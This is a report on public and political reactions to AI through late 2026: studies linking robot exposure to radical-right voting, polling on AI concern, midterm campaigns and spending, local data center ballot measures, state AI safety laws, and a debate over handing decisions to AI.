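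The penalty applies only when people know, or care, who made something. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people for the music service Deezer, 97% could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones. That November, an AI-generated song called "Walk My Walk" reached the top of Billboard's chart of country music downloads in the United States. The song made headlines around the world, but few people still buy downloads, and a few thousand sales were enough to top the chart. Deezer reported that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, but that they accounted for only roughly 0.5% of listening. George Orwell anticipated such music in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), where a machine called a versificator writes sentimental songs and a woman hanging out washing sings one of them with real feeling.

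Some writers attribute hostility to AI to a sense that it makes humans seem less special. Bratton's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* compares AI with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, which had the same effect, and sorts people's reactions into denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. These attitudes are familiar from the debate, but the scheme is of little use for forecasting, because nearly any reaction fits one of the five categories and Bratton says that they come in no particular order.

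### Selling work as human-made

If people value human work more, sellers have a reason to advertise it. The horror film *Heretic* (2024) ended with a notice that its makers had used no generative AI, and the television series *Pluribus* (2025) carried the line "This show was made by humans." In January 2025, the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for book covers. Writers register their books and give their word that a human wrote them, because there is no reliable test for AI text. These labels are evidence of what sellers think customers want, but they don't show whether anyone paid more or chose a different book because of them.

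Even a large premium for human-made work might not support many people. Suppose a town's shops sell only hand-drawn greeting cards, and then AI-made cards arrive at a fraction of the price. If one customer in ten insists on a hand-drawn card and will pay three times the old price for it, spending on hand-drawn cards falls to 30% of what it was. The remaining illustrators could charge more for each card and enjoy higher status than before, while most of their former colleagues looked for other work. Surveys could then accurately show both that customers prize human art more than ever and that most illustrators are worse off.

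## What polls, votes and laws show

In experiments, warning people about automation barely changes what they want from politicians. Living with automation seems to affect them more. American counties whose industries installed more robots between 2011 and 2015 swung further toward Donald Trump in 2016.

### Robots and votes

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) scored each local labor market in the mainland United States for its exposure to robots. They multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots per 1,000 workers that the industry had added nationally, and summed the results. An industry that added ten robots per 1,000 workers would add 1 point to the score where it employed a tenth of the workforce and 0.2 points where it employed a fiftieth. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012 in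 3,108 counties.

Before any adjustment, each extra point of exposure went with a 2-percentage-point gain for the Republicans. Adjusting for education, race, age, manufacturing and Chinese imports, and comparing counties only within the same state, cut the gain to 0.5 points. Frey and colleagues prefer an estimate of 1.3 points, which uses each area's mix of industries in 1980 so that recent local troubles don't distort the score. By that estimate, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved about 0.9 points further toward Trump than one at the 25th. But a town that already made cars in 1980 may have turned away from the Democrats for other long-standing reasons.

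Frey and colleagues calculate that if exposure to robots had grown 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, though her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01% of the vote. With the estimate of 0.5 points, she would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. There is fairly good evidence that robots helped Trump, but much weaker evidence that they decided the election.

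*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) measured exposure to robots in Europe for individuals rather than places. Someone's current job is a poor guide to their exposure, because a man who lost a factory job to a robot may now drive a delivery van. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations a similar person in the same region would probably have had before robots spread. They combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country was adding robots.

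Research by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that between the late 1990s and 2016, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three work. Average support for these parties was only about 5%. The link remained after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values. *We Were The Robots* (2019), an earlier version of the research, found that more exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

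In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that their anger led them to support the right rather than the left partly because labor unions had declined. If so, predicting this shift would have required knowing not only that jobs would be lost but also which organizations still represented the people who lost out.

### Why AI may not repeat the pattern

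Frey and colleagues expected automation to become a bigger political problem and warned of a backlash against technology. The simplest prediction from both studies is that people who lose work to AI will turn against whoever is in power and toward the radical right. In 2016, an American could do both by voting for Trump. Ten years later his party was in government, so a vote for it was no longer a vote against those in power.

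AI also threatens different workers from those robots replaced, who were mostly men without degrees in industrial towns. Language models are best at office work, much of which graduates do in large cities. American graduates lean toward the Democrats, and radical-right parties in Europe tend to do badly among graduates. A laid-off analyst might prefer a party that promised to tax AI companies. The clearest job losses so far are among people in their early twenties, who vote less than older people. Many big-city districts are also so safe for one party that a few thousand angry voters would not change the result.

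Voters may also be more likely to blame the technology than they were in 2016. Trump barely mentioned robots that year, and few people would have connected his promise to bring back factory jobs with automation. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can easily imagine it doing their job.

Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the American study for AI, comparing how much firms in each county use AI with how the county's vote changed. The overall result of the 2026 election can't test it, because voters who turn against the government may be reacting to prices, a war or a scandal.

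### What people tell pollsters

Americans became much warier of AI around the time ChatGPT appeared, and then their views settled. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to feel this way. In 2023, predicting no change would have given a much better forecast for 2025 than extending the earlier trend, even though AI improved greatly in those two years.

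Concern about AI varies widely between countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries and found that about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. South Korean factories use more robots per worker than those of any other country, so long experience of automation does not always make people fear AI.

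Polls from 2026 suggest that concern remains high, but their questions differ from Pew's, so they don't continue its series. In a September CNN poll, more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

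It is harder to tell how much AI affects people's votes. The table combines polls reported in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Was this the AI election?* (2026), Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) and Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). The polls come from the New York Times with Siena, the Republican firm Cygnal, Reuters with Ipsos, the polling company TrueDot, the Associated Press (AP) and NBC.

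| What the pollster asked | Pollster | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | New York Times/Siena | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| What drove your vote | Cygnal | 1% chose AI |
| Most important of 15 issues for your vote | TrueDot | 3% chose data centers |
| Most important problem facing the country | Reuters/Ipsos | 3% chose AI |
| Importance of AI data centers | AP | About 25% called them "crucial" |
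| Importance of AI and data centers to your vote | NBC | 56% called them a "crucial" or "major" factor |

TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its sample of voters. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey, but the random split makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss. A forecaster who said in 2024 that AI would be a major issue in the midterms could be right or wrong depending on which question was used to judge the forecast.

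People can feel strongly about an issue without putting it first. In Cygnal's poll, AI came last among the reasons for voting, yet people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on. This may also be why the *AI 2027* forecasters' measure of public attention did not rise.

### The midterm campaigns

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that their final count could be up to 261 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that hardly anybody had predicted so large a win.

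Their campaigns had talked about AI far more than in any earlier election. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two ads that mentioned large technology companies, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). In 2026, campaigns in 136 races for Congress or governor advertised on the subject. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, so it has an interest in showing that the message works. But candidates usually test a message before they spend heavily on it, so this many campaigns probably wouldn't have chosen one that their own polling showed was useless.

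Most of these ads were about the cost of living, or about politicians doing favors for rich donors. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. A few ads were about AI itself, including one in Montana in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction. Some Republicans also campaigned against the industry. A group backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

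Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Those that wanted stricter rules or less influence for AI companies spent $44.4 million, and those that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

| Groups | What they wanted | Main sources of money | General election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
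| Public First | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Anthropic | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | To make AI money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All their targets lost |

AI companies and their executives financed both sides, so this was partly a dispute within the industry. Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $3.2 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham's Senate campaign. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

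The results don't show that opposing AI wins elections. Gage credits the two groups in the last row with 11 wins out of 11, but this counts Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Public First's record is more informative because it supported candidates from both parties for the same reason. Its candidates mostly won or lost with their party, which suggests that the national swing mattered much more than the group's money or its cause.

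Hashim concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues the opposite, citing exit polls in which most voters called data centers a top issue. TrueDot's experiment weakens that argument, since people readily say an issue mattered when a pollster asks only how much it mattered. But a minor issue can decide a close race, and Hashim and colleagues point out that small groups of committed voters have swung elections over guns and abortion.

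### Forty-one votes on data centers

Frey and colleagues wonder whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened in Britain if ordinary workers had been able to vote. Most could not vote, so they petitioned Parliament and smashed machines. On November 3, 2026, residents of dozens of American towns and counties could vote directly on AI data centers.

The data center industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry, a pollster who ran a live tracker, counted 46 losses in 47 measures. On both counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 430 people voted. Across Lundry's 47 measures, 73% of about 260,000 votes favored restrictions.

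Voters were more hostile when they could picture what they were voting on:

| What the measure proposed | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Approval or rejection of a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
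| Procedural rules that did not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

Harwood's measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects, and three quarters of voters rejected it. The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for data centers to receive a tax break, and 87% of voters supported it.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Many of the votes therefore took place where opponents had already organized, so these places were not a random sample of the country. But exit polls of voters across the country gave a similar result. In the CBS poll, 76% opposed a data center in their own community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

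Opposition to data centers grows as they get closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers across the country, 40% supported them and 40% opposed them. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for one in the voter's own town. People who worry mainly about what AI will do to society should object to a data center wherever it is, so the increase suggests that many voters were thinking about the building itself.

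Electricity bills were the most common worry in TrueDot's survey, chosen by 23% of voters, followed by harm from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. Lundry argues that data centers were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could vote against, unlike grocery prices. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who mentioned the data centers themselves.

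### Who saw it coming

Many people had predicted a backlash against AI, usually over jobs. Frey and colleagues described that mechanism in 2018 but did not mention electricity bills. Neither did the researchers who later tested how people react to automation, who mostly asked about unemployment and retraining.

Even people who follow the industry closely seem to have been surprised. Tech Oversight thinks the number of ads would have shocked political commentators as late as January 2026. In *A generative election*, Merchant (2026) recalls that a year or two earlier nearly everyone assumed that data centers would keep expanding. These recollections are less reliable than predictions written down at the time.

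Some local campaigners noticed the problem early. Mahoney traces much of the current movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, reported in 2025 that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in under a year. That November, Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices after campaigning on rising bills. By the end of 2025, a forecaster could have predicted more such votes by extending the trend.

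Homeowners have long fought power lines, landfills and wind farms, and by 2022 engineers knew that training and running large AI models would take a great deal of electricity. Anyone who combined these two facts then could have predicted where the opposition would start, without knowing how good the models would become. Forecasters who focused on AI's capabilities had little reason to think about where companies would put the computers.

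Homeowners' interests were clear well in advance, but it was not clear which party would gain from their anger. Most Republican voters oppose having a data center nearby, yet *Newsweek* rated Republicans in Congress as supporters of data centers and Democrats as skeptics. Much of the difference comes from the choices of particular people. Technology executives donated to Trump's inauguration, and Trump based much of his economic program on AI. Under a president less close to the industry, Republicans might have been the ones running ads against data centers.

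### What governments have done

Voters complained mostly about their bills, but the main state laws on advanced AI deal with severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

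Public concern made it easier for legislators to pass such laws, but their content and timing depended on a few people. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 a year later. A forecaster could not have reliably predicted either decision from Californians' views on AI alone.

Hashim suspects that Congress will pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional investigations of AI companies. But any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the winning Democrats agree on little about AI. Restrictions on data centers seem easier to predict,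 because the governors who promised them have the power and a reason to keep their word. The day after the election, the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the country's planned growth in data center capacity.

Leaders have proposed more international action on AI than countries have committed to. On November 23, 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on December 31, so someone else will have to pursue it. A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)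 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

It was predictable that some leaders would ask for international rules, because no country can control AI developed elsewhere, and a country that restricts its own companies may lose business to other countries. The same competition makes a binding agreement harder to reach. Whether Britain succeeds will depend heavily on the American and Chinese governments.

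### Handing decisions to machines

Two days after Guterres spoke, the leaders of rival AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

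Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to *Newsweek*'s *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The disagreement was easy to foresee, since *Gradual Disempowerment* had already argued that politicians would come to depend on AI to advise them and draft their laws. But the timing of the public argument depended on one news story. The companies' positions may also partly reflect their rivalry, since Wang and Altman both run competitors of Anthropic and had something to gain from appearing more cautious about human control.

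Amodei's distinction will be hard to apply. A self-driving car already makes life-and-death decisions, but few people would say it governs anyone. A system that decides which patients get a hospital's last intensive-care beds also completes a task, but it exercises a kind of power that people usually expect a doctor or official to answer for. A promise that humans will always keep control, like the one Burnham wants, would have to specify whether someone must approve each of those decisions or only be able to switch the system off.
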